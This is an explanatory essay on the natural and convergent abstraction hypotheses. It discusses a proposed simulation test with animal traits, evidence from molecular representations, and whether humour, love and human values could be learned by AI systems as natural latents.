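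*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* turns this into a general account, in which learners converge if they face similar surroundings and pressures. Everything in the universe shares the same physics. People and their machines also share a scale of roughly a metre, a second and a kilogram, and systems that learn from human data share human culture too. On this account, aliens should discover arithmetic and solid objects, but should learn about chairs, money and promises only if they study the Earth.

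Several readers of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* couldn't see how its hypothesis differs from natural abstraction. One commenter compared the two to the evolution of wings and the physics of flight, since wings wouldn't have evolved separately in different animals if the physics hadn't favoured them. Another argued that the important pressures are close to universal, because every learner needs to predict well and save time and memory, and that the hypothesis would lose its interesting part if convergence required anything more. That condition separates the two hypotheses. They make the same predictions about networks trained on the same photographs, but differ on learners that share only the world and the need to be efficient.

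A test therefore has to change the world and the learners separately, which is easiest in a simulation. For example, simulated animals could have long or short fur, a fast or slow walk, and a high or low call. In the first world there are two species. One has long fur, a slow walk and a low call, and the other has short fur, a fast walk and a high call. Any one trait reveals the species, so the species is an exact natural latent containing 1 bit of information. In the second world, all eight combinations of traits are equally common, so the traits share no information.

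Researchers could then train learners with very different senses, designs and tasks in each world. One might use video, and another sonar and sound. If the world determines the concept, every capable learner that can detect at least two of the traits should develop something equivalent to "species" in the first world, and none should in the second. If the concept comes from the learners, it should appear in only some designs, or in both worlds. Because the learners' agreement could be shallow, the researchers would also need to alter the inputs until one learner assigns an animal to a different species, then check whether the others do too.

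A positive result would show that the patterns learners find can depend on the world, but not that real trees or dogs resemble the first world. To show that, researchers would need recordings that nobody chose or framed, from radar, sonar or a camera on an animal's collar. Chemistry offers partial evidence. Networks form similar representations of molecules whether they receive them as strings of symbols, graphs or positions of atoms, and networks that predict the forces between atoms become more alike as they improve. People's choices about what to photograph can't explain these similarities, but chemists still chose which molecules to include, and the comparisons need the same corrections for chance.

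Even with unlimited data, one set of concepts might not cover everything. Physicists describe light as rays when they design spectacles and as waves when they explain the colours of a soap bubble. Where the two descriptions meet, as in the faint extra bands inside some rainbows, physicists need mathematics that neither supplies alone. The theory can allow for this with different natural latents at different scales, but then two minds would share concepts only for the scales both had studied.

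### Love, humour and human values

Some concepts may depend on human minds, whatever camera or data is used. A commenter on the 2025 update to *The Plan* accepted that natural abstractions exist but made an exception for concepts that depend on how a mind is built. The commenter's examples were love, humour and probably consciousness, which may be natural for people and much less natural for AI systems.

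Whether a joke is funny depends on the relationship between its words and the listeners' brains. The same sounds can make one room laugh and mean nothing in a room where nobody speaks the language. A person can find out whether a joke is funny by listening to it, but a machine with a different kind of mind would have to work out how people react without having that reaction itself.

People are part of the world, though, so a machine that predicts them well needs some concept of what makes them laugh. Similarly, one could learn from any large random group of people that humans care about their children and dislike pain, so some facts about human values could be a natural latent over groups of people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pessimist about AI risk, accepts part of this. In a comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he expects an AI's concepts to noticeably match human ones for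 the "purely predictive aspects of the natural world".

The critics of the update also worry that predicting people's current values isn't enough, because those values change as people learn and argue, and the direction of change depends on how their minds work. A survey of values in 1700 would have found that many people accepted slavery. Two learners could fit that survey equally well and still disagree about what the same people would have thought after long reflection. Wentworth's plan needs a goal that remains good in new situations, so the values people would reach after reflection matter more to it than the ones they hold now. Another commenter argued that a machine with a human-like mind would be more likely to contain human concepts, but engineers would still have to find the right one and direct the machine towards it.

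*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* applies the same worry to goodness. Some people think the behaviour of Claude Opus 3, an older language model, suggests that training on human text leads to a general concept of good. The essay's author suspects that the match may be like the classifier's concept of an apple, which agrees with ours until someone tries to make it fail, but doesn't know. One commenter argued that human moral instincts are adaptations to living in large groups of mostly unrelated people, and that intelligent insects living in colonies might not share them. Another replied that instincts are different from concepts. People have concepts of complete selfishness and complete selflessness even though nobody is either, so an insect might understand human goodness without wanting it. This reply addresses whether an AI could have the concept, but not whether it would apply the concept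 as people would in cases they haven't yet thought about.

A program that recovered trees from pixels without labels, using any kind of sensor and network, would be a major success for the theory, but it wouldn't settle whether love or human values can be found the same way. A photograph of a tree contains the bark, leaves and branches that reveal it, but a photograph of people laughing doesn't show what they found funny or why. People can also check the program's answers for trees, and mistaking a tall shrub for a tree does little harm. There is no agreed list of answers for human values in unfamiliar situations, and a powerful system that pursued a slightly wrong version of them could do a great deal of harm. Failure with trees would be a bad sign for values too, because values are probably much harder to find.
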